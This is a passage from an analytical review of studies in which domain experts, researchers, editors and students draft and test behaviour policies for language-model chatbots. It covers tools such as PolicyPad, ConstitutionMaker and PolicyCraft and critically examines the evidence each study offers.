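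The criteria in the second step were new. They come from heuristic evaluation, in which usability specialists check a product against a short list of general principles. Feng and colleagues later gave groups three to start with: write clearly and precisely, say when a rule applies only in some situations, and draw on real professional practice. Groups use the criteria to judge the document and the cases to judge the model's answers. The criteria were meant to keep experts thinking about substance, though "clearly and precisely" could easily lead a group back to arguing over wording. Experts can also help set criteria for judging a model's answers. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is a 12-week ethnographic study of a university team building a teaching chatbot. It found that the team developed its evaluation criteria together with experts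 in teaching.

The loop is meant to produce a rough policy. Feng and colleagues would use it after a model's basic safety training and before any training that needs a policy, such as deliberative alignment. They leave turning the rough policy into something like the Model Spec for future research. That step could undo much of the experts' work, because revising the text may change how a model applies it, so ideally the experts would test the revised version too.

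### Prototypes of laws and public services

Designers build rough versions early because these take little effort to change. Kimbell and Bailey (2017), in *Prototyping and the New Spirit of Policymaking*, trace the practice through computing, product design and interaction design, and quote a 1987 definition of a prototype as a working model, "albeit crude and incomplete, speedily constructed". People are also more willing to criticise something that clearly isn't finished, according to Quicksey and Meierling in *Policy Prototypes*. They are practitioners writing from experience and offer no measurements of this.

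Governments had tried prototyping well before anyone applied it to language models. Quicksey and Meierling describe a project at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where documents went missing when veterans' appeals moved from one office to another. Much of the trouble came from a paper form called Form 8. Designers from the company Nava first made a digital version, and the share of missing documents fell from 40 percent to 2 percent, but errors in the data remained. When the designers went back to the staff, they discovered that the information on the form already existed elsewhere, which no one would have learned by rewording the form. A second prototype flagged mismatches automatically, the form turned out to be unnecessary, and the regulations no longer require it.

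A law is much harder to try out than an office procedure. Let's Talk Privacy, a project hosted by MIT, interviewed 41 people about three draft federal bills on data and privacy. Its *Policy Prototyping Guide* recommends choosing three to five features of a bill, sketching what they might look like on a screen, and asking people to think aloud as they look at it. The team then edits the bill or the sketch and repeats the process. An interviewee can say that a button for exporting personal data is confusing, but the sketch can't show whether companies would comply with the law or whether anyone would press the button after the first week.

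Preparation can also be slow. In *Participatory policy design*, Nogueira and Schmidt (2021) describe a project on food waste in Chicago in which three months of interviews and observation preceded the workshop where people designed new ways to collaborate.

People can see how a model acts on a draft LLM policy without waiting for a legislature to pass it or a company to build anything. In the privacy project, by contrast, interviewees could only react to someone's guess about the text's effects.

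This fast feedback only covers the model's answers, though. Clinicians can see straight away that a new rule makes the model ask how safe someone feels. But the outcomes that matter most for mental health are whether people who get that question are more likely to find help, and whether they are still well six months later. Those would take about as long to discover as the effects of a change in the law.

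### Researchers who corrected their own chatbots

In two workshop studies from 2026, people outside AI companies also said how a model should behave. The studies differ in what participants could change and whether they saw the result.

For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues worked with 12 academics who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, the participants kept a diary of occasions when a model's answer didn't fit their needs, noting what they had asked, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it turned out. They then met in four groups of three, for about three hours, to discuss which of their values had been at stake and to design better ways of interacting with a model. To get past the habit of rewriting prompts, they picked pictures as metaphors. One participant chose goat herding, because a few rogue answers can ruin everything.

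In practice, participants changed their own prompts, and they saw the effect at once. One asked for a shorter answer without "redundant pretentious words" and complained that prompting back and forth took longer than drawing the thing by hand would have. Another started a fresh chat to keep earlier prompts from interfering, and thought the new output had fewer contradictions. Some weren't interested in learning to prompt better, and several groups considered not using the model a legitimate response.

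Each of these fixes helped one person in one conversation. For example, a participant who asked a broad question about movements against slavery got mostly American material. A written policy could help everyone who asked later by telling the model to draw on several regions when a question doesn't name one. The workshop organizers asked for interface ideas rather than rules like this. One participant sketched a world map showing where an answer's content came from, with a compass for shifting its focus. Nobody built the map or any of the other designs, so their effects couldn't be observed. Arzberger and colleagues say that several proposals stayed abstract and that participants often struggled to derive a value from a bad answer and a feature from a value.

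The diaries are a useful record of what annoys researchers about these models. They can't show how often these annoyances occur, because the participants were looking for problems and the study team had recruited them through its own academic networks.

### Editors who wrote rules for an encyclopedia's chatbot

The workshops in *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) were more like the OpenAI workshops, because participants did write a shared policy. A Nordic online encyclopedia was developing a chatbot that answers questions from its articles. Four senior editors attended each of two workshops, and three attended both. The first was a general discussion of hopes and worries. The editors wanted reliable sources and a tone better suited to young readers, but it wasn't clear how to turn these wishes into instructions for a model.

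Before the second workshop, the researchers gave the editors 20 real questions and answers from a public prototype, and each editor corrected three of them. In one exchange, a user asked about train departures, and the chatbot described the history and geography of the stations before mentioning that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. At the workshop, the group discussed the corrections and drew up a list of principles from them.

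The researchers then presented four deliberately provocative answers. They had prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write as different characters, including a popular-science storyteller and a social-media personality who used emojis. The editors had to justify every correction by citing an item on their list, and if nothing fitted, they had to change the list. This is a good way for any group drafting a policy to find gaps in it.

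The invented answers succeeded in drawing strong objections from the editors to things they hadn't put into words before, such as addressing the reader as "you". One said that trying to "crawl into the reader's head" put an encyclopedia on shaky ground. Enni and colleagues note that the editors talked about content when they saw real answers and about tone when they saw invented ones, and take this as a sign of two forms of editorial knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the invented answers weren't based on the encyclopedia's articles, which left little besides tone to correct. Either way, the choice of cases strongly influenced which rules the group wrote.

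The final standard had five values and twelve rules. Among other things, the chatbot should open with a paragraph that summarises the answer, define essential concepts, and avoid figurative language. This style was more formal than the project had planned and is in tension with the wish to reach younger readers, though nobody consulted any readers about it. Enni and colleagues think the formality shows that the method brought out what the editors value. It could equally show that people who have spent years writing encyclopedia articles prefer that style everywhere.

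The editors had more influence on a working system than the 12 academics did. In response to the editors' rules, the project team replaced the chatbot's conversational style with an impersonal format, mainly by changing the material in the model's prompt and restricting the form of its output. But the editors had tested their rules on prepared texts, not on a model that was following them, and Enni and colleagues describe no later session in which the editors checked the new answers. The researchers recommend regular reviews for checking such answers.

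They also had no control over what happened to the rules afterward. Kimbell and Bailey warned in 2017 that prototyping inside government could absorb dissent and strengthen existing power. Their argument was conceptual and included no case studies, but the encyclopedia is a fairly mild example of this risk. Its management owns the project, cares at least as much about accessibility as about trustworthiness, and can drop any of the twelve rules without asking the editors.

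## Controlled studies of tools for drafting and testing rules

OpenAI's clinicians and the encyclopedia's editors each used only one method, so nobody can tell what another method would have produced. Researchers who build tools for writing rules often have the same people write rules twice, once with the full tool and once with a cut-down version. Because each person uses both versions, differences in how fast or fussy people are don't bias the comparison. But the result still depends on what the cut-down version leaves out and what the researchers measure.

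The earliest of these tools were for one author working alone.

### Turning a complaint into a rule

In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2023) first watched eight employees of a large technology company write rules for chatbots. The employees could often tell that they disliked an answer, but they struggled to say why and to phrase the reason as a rule. Vague rules generally worked less well than rules that stated what should happen and when.

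ConstitutionMaker does much of the phrasing when authors write rules for a chatbot. At each turn of a conversation, it shows three possible answers, and the author can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them. For praise and criticism, a language model suggests three reasons, and the author picks one or types another. The tool turns the reason into a rule and adds it to the chatbot's prompt. In one session, a participant mentioned a week's holiday in Japan and the chatbot immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She complained that it hadn't considered the user's interests, and the tool wrote a rule that the chatbot should ask about interests before proposing an itinerary. After adding a rule, authors can rewind the conversation to see whether it makes a difference.

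Fourteen professionals with some experience writing prompts used ConstitutionMaker for 20 minutes on one chatbot and a simpler version for 20 minutes on another. One chatbot planned holidays and the other planned meals. The simpler version showed one answer at a time, and participants had to write every rule themselves. They wrote an average of 6.8 rules per chatbot with ConstitutionMaker and 4.4 with the simpler version. Twelve of the 14 preferred ConstitutionMaker. Participants also found it less mentally demanding and thought their rules guided the chatbot better (5.8 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale).

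The number of rules is a weak measure of success, partly because Petridis and colleagues encouraged all participants to write at least ten. It also doesn't measure how much of the thinking they did themselves. For 45 of the 95 rules they wrote with the tool, they picked a reason from the model's list.

The tool also changed what people wrote rules about. With the simpler version, they mostly wrote a rule when the chatbot had done something wrong. With three answers to compare, they noticed good features they might not have thought to ask for. One participant, planning a trip with two young children, saw that only one of the three answers indicated which hikes would suit the children, and wrote a rule about using what the user has already said.

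Some rules backfired. One participant praised the chatbot for asking about his budget, the tool made this a rule, and from then on the chatbot asked about the budget and nothing else before recommending a destination. Another participant, using the simpler version, wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations and later a rule requiring exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between them. Participants caught these failures because they could see the answers. Nobody measured how often the chatbots followed the rest of the rules.

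### Finding out which cases a rule covers

A policy author who works through one conversation at a time can't easily tell how many other conversations a rule will affect. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with Policy Projector, a tool developed at Apple. It plots hundreds of cases as dots on a map, with similar outputs close together. The policy author defines a concept, such as "medical advice", and a model finds the cases that match it. The policy author can then add an if-then rule that tells the system to block the output, add a warning, or steer the model towards or away from a concept when a case contains certain concepts.

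Twelve Apple employees who worked on AI safety tried the tool on an imaginary feature that summarises incoming emails and texts. They worked with 400 messages that testers had written to expose problems, many of them offensive or violent. In hour-long sessions, they wrote 24 rules in total. One participant realised that a filter for violent content could hide a threat from the person it targeted, and wrote a rule to deliver such summaries with a warning. Participants also defined 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct. Even though they worked at the same company and looked at the same messages, they mostly worried about different things, which is a reason to doubt that any one author would find all the gaps in a policy.

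The Policy Projector study had no second tool for comparison, so participants compared Policy Projector with their memory of their usual work. Most said it made finding gaps and writing rules easier. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't support reliable numerical claims about whether the tool changes outcomes.

The researchers did test the tool's components separately. On 300 cases, the model that matches cases to concepts agreed with a researcher's labels 86 percent of the time. It found nearly every case that belonged to a concept, but about a third of the cases it picked didn't belong. That's acceptable when an author reviews the matches, but a rule that blocked every match would block a lot of harmless messages. The researchers also trained a small model to leave out concepts such as name-calling, using five examples per concept. The share of its summaries containing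 the unwanted concept fell from 72 percent to 31 percent after this training.

### One rule's path through PolicyPad

PolicyPad, which Feng and colleagues developed from the OpenAI workshops, is for small groups rather than single authors. The example below follows one rule through the tool. The features are real, but the case and the rule are invented.

Three lawyers are writing a policy for legal questions in a document they can all edit at once. The criteria for a good policy are already at the top, followed by a few general objectives. Each lawyer also has a private panel of cases beside the document. One lawyer opens a case in which a tenant with broken heating asks whether she can stop paying rent. The model's answer is that she can, as long as she gives written notice first.

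The lawyer thinks this is dangerous, because the correct answer depends on where the tenant lives. She regenerates the model's answer and gets much the same one. Then she continues the conversation as the tenant, asking how soon she can stop paying, and the model gives a number of days. Feng and colleagues kept the panel for these experiments private so that people could pursue their own concerns without the group influencing them.

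To show her colleagues the problem, she types "@" and the case's title, which adds the case to the shared document as a small button. When she flags the answer, the button glows orange. A colleague expands it into a card that shows the whole conversation, and the three of them edit the answer together. They delete the confident "yes" and add a question about where the tenant lives and a warning that withholding rent can lead to eviction in some places.

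When the lawyers save the edited answer and close the card, PolicyPad sends their edits, along with the current policy and criteria, to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model suggests a rule: "Ask where the user lives before saying what the law allows." They accept the rule, and PolicyPad adds it to the policy. If they had wanted to argue about the wording first, they could have put the rule in a drafting block, a part of the document that people can read but the model ignores.

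Finally, the lawyers save a new version of the policy. PolicyPad answers every case again under the new text, and o4-mini checks the document against the criteria. Suppose it marks as unmet the criterion that a rule must make clear when it applies. The lawyers agree, since someone who only wants to know what "sublet" means shouldn't have to give an address. They limit the rule to questions whose answer depends on local law and save again. They could also have overruled the check, which is meant to start a discussion.

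The automatic check covers only the text of the policy, so the lawyers have to read the model's answers to find out whether those answers follow the rules.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answers the cases. It receives the policy as a system prompt, with extra instructions to make it comply. Feng and colleagues chose it because its answers resemble those of popular chatbots and Meta hadn't trained a detailed policy into it beyond basic guardrails. The lack of a detailed policy makes the effect of a draft easier to see, but the same rule could work differently on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose training already includes a long policy that may conflict with the rule.

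### Eight groups and two tools

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts in eight groups of two to four. Ten of the experts worked in mental health and averaged 10.5 years of practical experience. The other twelve worked in law and averaged 5.6 years, and nine of them were still studying, mostly for a master's degree. Five of the mental-health experts had also taken part in the workshops that led to PolicyPad, so they may have favored it.

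Each group used both PolicyPad and a simpler editor, and the researchers varied which came first. The group wrote rules about the model's conversational tone with one tool and guardrails, meaning firm limits for safety and legal compliance, with the other. The researchers also varied which tool went with which task, so groups didn't always use the same tool for the easier task.

| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
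|---|---|---|
| Shared document | Yes | Yes |
| Model that follows the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Cases | Full conversations inside the tool | Users' opening messages in a separate document, on request |
| Joint editing of answers, with suggested rules | Yes | No |
| Automatic check against criteria | Yes | No |
| Demonstration | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Drafting | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Statements judged novel | 40 (51.9%) | 10 (18.2%) |

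Judging from the percentages, the groups wrote about 77 statements with PolicyPad, of which about 37 repeated existing policies, and about 55 with the simpler editor, of which about 45 did. On average, a group wrote five novel statements per session with PolicyPad and one or two with the editor. Feng and colleagues give totals rather than a count for each group, so a few prolific groups could account for much of the difference.

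After the sessions, each group rated policies written by another group in the same field. The experts scored how well each policy covered the important considerations and how much they agreed with it. The typical score was 4 out of 5 on both questions for both tools, with no statistically significant difference. There were only 22 raters, so the study can't rule out a modest difference in quality, but there was no sign that the extra novelty led other professionals to rate the policies higher.

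Several participants liked being able to point at a particular part of an answer while discussing it. Groups using the simpler editor improvised this by sharing a screen or pasting an answer into the document, whether or not they had already used PolicyPad. That behaviour is more convincing than praise in an interview because people went to some trouble to reproduce a missing feature.

### How the researchers judged novelty

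A statement counted as novel if it added something to three existing sources: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. Readers tire and miss things when comparing each statement with all of that text, so Feng and colleagues had a model do the first pass.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each statement three times, with a different definition of novelty each time. They counted a statement as not novel unless GPT-4.1 called it novel all three times. For the remaining statements, GPT-4.1 retrieved the most relevant passages from the existing policies, and the first author checked these for invented quotes and omissions. Two members of the research team then made the final decisions, first separately and then by discussing their disagreements. They still disagreed on two statements, which they counted as not novel.

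Before the discussion, the two annotators' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the statements, a kappa of 0.41 means the annotators agreed on about 70 percent of them. This agreement is low for a judgment that the main result depends on. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of "novel".

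Random mistakes probably can't explain the result, though. For PolicyPad's share to fall to the simpler editor's 18.2 percent, 26 of its 40 statements labeled novel would have to be mislabeled, with no mistakes in the other direction. Systematic bias is a more serious concern. The annotators belonged to the team that built PolicyPad, and Feng and colleagues don't mention hiding which tool each statement came from. GPT-4.1's first pass may also have been biased, because another OpenAI model had phrased some of the PolicyPad statements, possibly in a way that GPT-4.1 was more likely to call novel.

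The set of existing policies is also out of date. It included the April 2025 Model Spec and the 2023 constitution, which both companies have since rewritten, so some of the 40 statements might no longer count as novel.

### What the new rules said

Many of the novel statements were about when the model should refer someone to a professional. One group of lawyers proposed that the model answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. This is close to OpenAI's 2024 rule about giving information without regulated advice, but it's easier to apply because a reader can sort most questions by their wording. A group of mental-health experts wanted the model to offer empathy and reassurance but refer the user to a therapist once the conversation reached specific treatments, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

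Other statements set out professional procedures. Two of the mental-health groups wanted the model, except in high-risk situations, to use techniques from motivational interviewing, in which a therapist draws out a client's own reasons to change. Another group wrote that if someone needs a crisis line, the model should supply it "succinctly and without much additional text". This is a good example of what expertise adds, because a careful engineer might well have surrounded the number with caveats and sympathy.

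Experts also wanted the model to ask more questions at the start. One group of lawyers would require users to state their jurisdiction before getting a full answer. Another would have the model withhold help if it couldn't find out essential details, such as the date and location of an alleged offence. The second rule seems risky, because frightened people who can't supply those details may most need to be told to find a lawyer and say nothing until then.

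Some professional habits don't transfer well to a chatbot. One mental-health group wanted the model to explain early on, as therapists do, when it would break confidentiality, and to remind users in those situations that the conversation isn't confidential. But therapists are describing exceptions to a promise of confidentiality that chatbot users generally don't have, and hearing the exceptions could lead users to assume that everything else they say is protected. The group could have noticed this problem by reading the model's answer as a worried user might, but only if they had thought to look for it.

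Professionals also have an interest in rules that send people to professionals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that experts could end up writing policies for a cheaper substitute for themselves, and they present experts' ability to write guardrails against imitation instead as a benefit of the method. Several groups wrote such guardrails. They may have done so entirely for safety, but a novelty count doesn't show whether a rule protects clients or the profession.

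### Where the groups disagreed

Feng and colleagues observed that participants tended to agree with others in their group and rarely challenged them. They suggest that people wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with new collaborators. The 25-minute limit probably encouraged this too, because it's easier to add your own rule in that time than to argue about someone else's.

The groups differed from one another. Mental-health experts were divided on whether the model should act like a therapist, and some concluded that it could do so while people waited for professional care. Some wanted the model's tone to stay generic until it had properly assessed the user, while others wanted its empathy to match the distress the user expressed. A person who writes "I can't do this any more" would get quite different first replies under these two rules.

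Some legal experts thought it irresponsible for the model to suggest any legal action. Others didn't mind, because an AI system isn't bound by the rules that bind lawyers. Legal experts in an earlier study had unanimously opposed such suggestions, so their agreement may have depended partly on which experts took part.

The lawyers also argued about the criteria. One of the three the researchers supplied was that a policy should draw on real professional practice. Two of the legal groups questioned whether this criterion should apply at all, and one expert pointed out that a model bound by lawyers' ethical rules couldn't even suggest an answer. Feng and colleagues had asked the experts to rate how well each policy met the criteria, but dropped this question from the analysis when they realized that not everyone accepted the criteria.

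The two professions also disagreed with each other. Mental-health experts considered empathy essential, while legal experts thought it undesirable. The legal experts broadly agreed that a model shouldn't act like a lawyer, but the mental-health experts argued both for and against it acting like a therapist. These differences are easy to accommodate because a company can use separate rules for the two subjects. Disagreements within a profession are harder to accommodate because a chatbot can give only one first reply to a person in distress.

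Feng and colleagues propose further rounds with cases chosen to target each disagreement, but they didn't have time to try this. For example, experts who disagree about therapist-like models in general might agree once they see how such models handle a panic attack at night and a request for a diagnosis. Until someone runs these rounds, agreement within a group of three is poor evidence that a rule has wide support. The peer ratings add little evidence, because each expert scored a whole policy and could have given a 4 to one containing a rule they would have opposed.

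More time and a mixture of professions may produce more argument. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes a process in which legal experts, security specialists and AI scientists revised policies through meetings, Slack messages and tracked changes until they all agreed. The legal staff were more cautious about vocabulary and often brought documents to support the changes they wanted. That study had no comparison either, but hardly anyone could bring evidence to a dispute over a word in a 25-minute session. PolicyCraft, a tool in which people discuss and vote on individual cases, instead prompts everyone for their position.

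### Why the comparison can't isolate the value of testing

The clinicians in OpenAI's workshops had wanted a model that followed their rules. The PolicyPad study can't show whether such a model helps people write better rules, because both PolicyPad and the simpler editor included the same one. Feng and colleagues observed experts in both conditions noticing a problem in an answer, changing the policy and seeing the answer improve.

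The difference must come from something else in the table. With PolicyPad, the groups also had full conversations to read, a way to edit answers together, suggested rules, criteria with an automatic check, and ten more minutes of demonstration, during which they could start thinking about the subject. Any of these could have contributed, and the criteria may have mattered a lot. Feng and colleagues report that the criterion about professional practice started the discussions of motivational interviewing in three of the four mental-health groups, and procedures of this kind were then among the novel statements. If the criterion led to those statements, some of the novelty came from a single sentence supplied by the researchers, which they could also have pasted into the simpler editor.

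The suggested rules are another strong candidate. The experts accepted every suggestion they received. One group started slowly and sped up considerably once suggestions began to arrive, and one expert said that even imperfect suggestions gave the group ideas. Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the 77 statements, or of the 40 novel ones, began as suggestions.

Each suggestion starts from the experts' own changes to an answer, so it isn't simply the model's idea. If three lawyers replace a confident "yes" with a question about location, the resulting rule reflects their judgment. But an acceptance rate of 100 percent is a little worrying. It could mean that every suggestion captured what the experts meant, or that they accepted some because accepting was quick and the wording looked professional. In a similar study, described in the next part, counsellors had to edit 11 percent of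 the rules that a model wrote from their feedback.

To isolate the value of testing, the study would need a third condition with the same shared editor but no model. Another condition could keep everything in PolicyPad except the suggestions. Each added condition would require more groups of experts, who are expensive and hard to schedule. This is presumably why Feng and colleagues compared two complete setups.

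So far, the evidence that testing helps comes mainly from what people say about it. *LLARS* (2026) reports interviews with six domain experts and three developers who had used a shared workspace to write and test prompts for online counselling. The experts said that trying prompts directly on a model gave them a feel for how to phrase a task to get the output they wanted. This benefit is plausible and fits what the clinicians asked for, but nobody compared the experts' prompts with prompts written without such testing.

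Even a perfect comparison of novelty would not show which rules are good, since a novel rule can be useless and a legal chatbot may need exactly what the Model Spec already says. Specialists can also write novel rules fairly easily by this measure, because the existing policies are mostly general documents that leave out the details of therapy and law. The result does show that experts can fill in many such details within half an hour when a tool helps them. To learn whether the details help anyone, researchers would need to show people the model's answers under each policy and find out which answers they understood better or acted on more safely.

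### Checking whether the model obeyed

The experts judged whether the model followed the rules by reading its answers during the session. At the end of one session, a lawyer said that the model was implementing everything the group had discussed. The lawyer may well have been right, but the group had started with only five cases, and the people judging the answers had just written the rules.

*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) adapted ConstitutionMaker's method for counsellors who wanted simulated patients for trainees to practise on. In a pilot, four of the researchers talked to the simulated patients and rated 276 of their responses. Of these, 55 (20 percent) fell short, either because GPT-4 hadn't followed all the rules or because the response didn't suit the conversation. Some failures came from applying a rule at the wrong time. For example, a patient who was supposed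 to hesitate when someone offered encouragement would hesitate when nobody had.

If one answer in five fails, and failures are independent, a group that reads five answers has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no failure. Newer models probably fail less often. If one answer in twenty fails, the chance of seeing no failure rises to 77 percent.

Louie and colleagues also measured how much people overrate their own work. Twenty-five counselling experts each made two simulated patients, one from a written description alone and one with added rules. They rated the patient with rules 0.80 points more authentic on a seven-point scale. Five counsellors who read the transcripts without knowing which was which also found an improvement, but of 0.31 points, less than half as much. Therapists and lawyers could easily overrate answers that they had helped to shape, and nobody in the PolicyPad study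 rated the answers blind.

Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, measured adherence much more directly, using a task where it is easier to measure. They asked 16 university students in South Korea to write instructions for a model that moderates comments, once for a campus forum and once for restaurant reviews. The instructions were meant to allow criticism but block personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations, and the students could decide where to draw the line. Each student had up to ten minutes with the full tool and up to ten with a plain editor.

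The full tool generates comments that the current instructions are likely to handle badly. When the model gets one wrong, the student marks it and gives a reason. The tool then writes three similar comments to check whether the reason holds for them too, and suggests a change to the instructions. Because a rule that fixes one case often breaks another, the tool runs the new version on every comment collected so far. Students using the plain editor could still test comments on the model, but they had to think up the comments and write the changes themselves.

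Afterwards, the students labelled 20 real comments they hadn't seen, and Lee and Kahng compared these labels with the model's verdicts. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model flags comments the student would allow or misses comments the student would stop. Instructions written with the full tool scored 0.69 on average, and those written with the editor scored 0.56. The students wrote about the same number of rules with each (3.3 and 3.0), but nine of the 16 included concrete examples when they used the full tool, compared with two when they used the editor. Four students wrote instructions in the plain editor that didn't change any of the model's default verdicts, and they couldn't have known this from reading the instructions.

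This comparison has the same flaw as PolicyPad's, because the full tool combined generated cases with suggested wording. The students also labelled the 20 comments after using the tool, so its examples may have changed what they wanted as well as how well they expressed it. Lee and Kahng also ran a simulation that separates the effects of some of the parts, using programs that followed fixed moderation rules in place of the students. One round of revision raised the model's accuracy on unseen comments from 40 to 43 percent without reasons and similar comments, and to 50 percent with them. In longer runs, accuracy levelled off at about 59 percent after seven rounds, even though each program had exact rules to follow and the model only had to choose between two verdicts.

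PolicyPad's groups could have borrowed part of this method by setting aside some cases before drafting and reading the answers to them at the end. Scoring those answers would still be harder than scoring a moderator's verdicts, because many different replies to a person in distress can be acceptable. Louie and colleagues handled a similar problem by having a model split each rule into yes-or-no questions, check whether each question applied to that moment in the conversation, and use the questions to correct responses automatically. Counsellors compared the corrected and original responses to 40 difficult moments, and judged that the corrected response followed the rules better in 35 percent of cases and worse in 5 percent. A group of therapists could put the same kind of questions to colleagues who had never seen the policy. A question like "Did the answer ask how safe the person feels?"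 is quick to answer, and the colleagues would have no rules of their own to defend.

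## Field studies of communities that write rules from cases

Field studies follow people who are affected by the rules they write, such as students who write the rules for their own class, or members of an online community who instruct a bot that then replies to them all week. The lawyers and therapists who tried PolicyPad wrote rules for 25 minutes and were never subject to them afterward.

Two field studies, by overlapping teams, use a method called case-grounded deliberation. People vote on what should happen in a concrete case, regardless of the current rule. They separately record the outcome the rule would give, and revise the rule where that outcome conflicts with the vote.

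### Voting on a case and labelling it

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a website for writing rules from cases. The researchers tried it in two university classes that were writing rules about students' use of AI. One starting rule let students freely use AI for coding assignments if they credited it. The instructors attached a case in which a student, Priya, pastes in AI-written code and credits the AI, but later can't explain what the code does.

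People label a case like this by how the current rule treats it (allowed, disallowed or ambiguous), then vote on what they think should happen. The instructors labelled Priya's case as allowed, which is a fair reading of the rule. If most students then vote to disallow it, a yellow message appears beside the rule, suggesting that it may need editing to match the majority vote.

Anyone can then edit the rule, but they must review the labels on all the cases attached to the rule before submitting the change. A student who adds that people must understand the code they submit would relabel Priya's case as disallowed, and the message would disappear. The votes stay as they were because they belong to the case, not to the rule's wording. For the same reason, nobody can edit a case after creating it. People see how others voted only after voting themselves. Kuo and colleagues intended this to encourage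 voting, but it should also make it harder to follow the crowd.

Comparing labels with votes helps a group work out what kind of disagreement it has:

| Votes on the case | Label | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would disallow it | Allowed | The rule permits something that most people oppose |
| Most people would disallow it | Ambiguous | People agree on the outcome, but the wording is unclear |
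| Divided, or mostly unsure | Any | People disagree about the case itself, or haven't made up their minds |

Better wording can fix the first two problems but not the last. For example, the classes also started with a rule that students could brainstorm project ideas with AI if the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". In one of the attached cases, a student called Emily gives a chatbot her group's discarded ideas, and the group uses a great idea it suggests in response. The instructors labelled this case ambiguous. If two students argue about the rule but would both allow what Emily did, they only need clearer wording. If only one would allow it, they disagree about what counts as your own idea, and rewording the rule can at best hide that disagreement.

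People may also vote differently because the case leaves something out. One student might assume that Priya's assignment was meant to teach coding, while another assumes that the code was a minor part of a design project. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes an earlier method for group judgments that scores each case separately for ambiguity and disagreement. If the ambiguity score is high, the organisers add context to the case. If the disagreement score is high, a new group discusses the case and suggests a guideline for resolving it.

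PolicyCraft is less careful about disagreement. It compares the label with the majority vote, so a vote of 11 to 9 can trigger the same message as a vote of 20 to 0. The website displays the percentages, but an editor who follows the message's suggestion will write the view of the 11 voters into the rule. If most people vote "unsure", no message appears, because the group needs to discuss the case before using it to change anything.

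### Three days in two classes

The 68 students were taking elective classes on how people interact with technology, each taught by one of the study's co-authors. In each class, the researchers randomly assigned about half the students to PolicyCraft and the rest to a simpler site that let them write, edit and discuss rules but had no features for cases. Both groups started with the same three rules. They began with 45 minutes in class, used their site at least three more times before the next class two days later, and then voted on which rules to adopt. The students knew the results would inform the official course policy.

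| | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 1, simpler site | Class 2, PolicyCraft | Class 2, simpler site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Rules in the final vote | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Rules with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Average vote entropy | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

"Majority support" required upvotes to exceed downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group, which is stricter than a simple majority. If all 20 students in a group voted, 15 to 5 would fail and 16 to 4 would pass.

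Entropy measures how divided a vote is:

H = −(p_u log₂ p_u + p_d log₂ p_d)

Here p_u is the share of upvotes and p_d is the share of downvotes. Entropy ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. In Class 1, the PolicyCraft group voted 18 to 1 for a rule that let students use AI to understand course material as long as their work reflected their own analysis. The shares are 0.947 and 0.053, so the entropy is about 0.30 (0.074 + 0.224). The same group voted 13 to 4 against a rule that required students to submit their chat logs even if they had only used AI for brainstorming, which gives an entropy of about 0.79 (0.491 + 0.296).

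A vote of 13 to 4 would also score 0.79, and a rule that everyone rejected would score 0, because entropy measures how much voters agree and not whether they approve of the rule. A 90–10 vote has an entropy of 0.47, and an 84–16 vote about 0.63. The groups using the simpler site were therefore not sharply divided on most rules, but they agreed somewhat less and proposed many more rules that failed.

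The study's participation credit may explain some of those failures. Students received credit for completing at least seven actions in each of the three periods. Adding a case or giving a reason for a vote counted as an action on PolicyCraft, but only work on rules and discussions counted on the simpler site, so students there who were short of actions had more reason to propose another rule. In Class 2, the two groups had almost the same number of supported rules (8 and 7), and the percentages differ mainly because one group had 12 rules that fell short and the other had 3.

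Kuo and colleagues also report a regression across all 80 rules in which PolicyCraft's rules had significantly lower entropy (p = 0.02). But the same students voted on every rule in their group, so the rules aren't independent. There were only four groups, and one or two persuasive students could have shifted the result for a whole group.

The finished rules are the best evidence that the cases helped. In Class 2, the PolicyCraft group added to its coding rule that students should show they understand any code the AI wrote. The other group's rule only specified how to mark AI-written code with comments. Priya would break the first rule but could easily follow the second. In Class 1, the PolicyCraft group's brainstorming rule listed acceptable ways to take part, such as improving or researching the AI's ideas. The other group kept the phrase about ideas ultimately coming from students, so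 Emily still wouldn't know whether she was following the rule.

However, the instructors had written the cases about Priya and Emily, and only the PolicyCraft groups received them. Giving the other groups the same six cases on paper might have produced some of the same improvements. Unlike the simpler site, PolicyCraft also had three AI assistants for drafting rules and cases. They probably made little difference, since the 32 students with access used them only 26 times in total.

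Each time students on either site created or edited a rule, they said what had prompted it. A specific case was the reason 58 percent of the time on PolicyCraft and 53 percent on the simpler site. The sites differed more in how often students used cases that someone else had shared, which prompted 32 percent of the changes on PolicyCraft and 19 percent on the simpler site. PolicyCraft users also found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed, rating this about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The main benefit may therefore have been that students could see the cases their classmates had in mind.

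### Whether outsiders liked the rules

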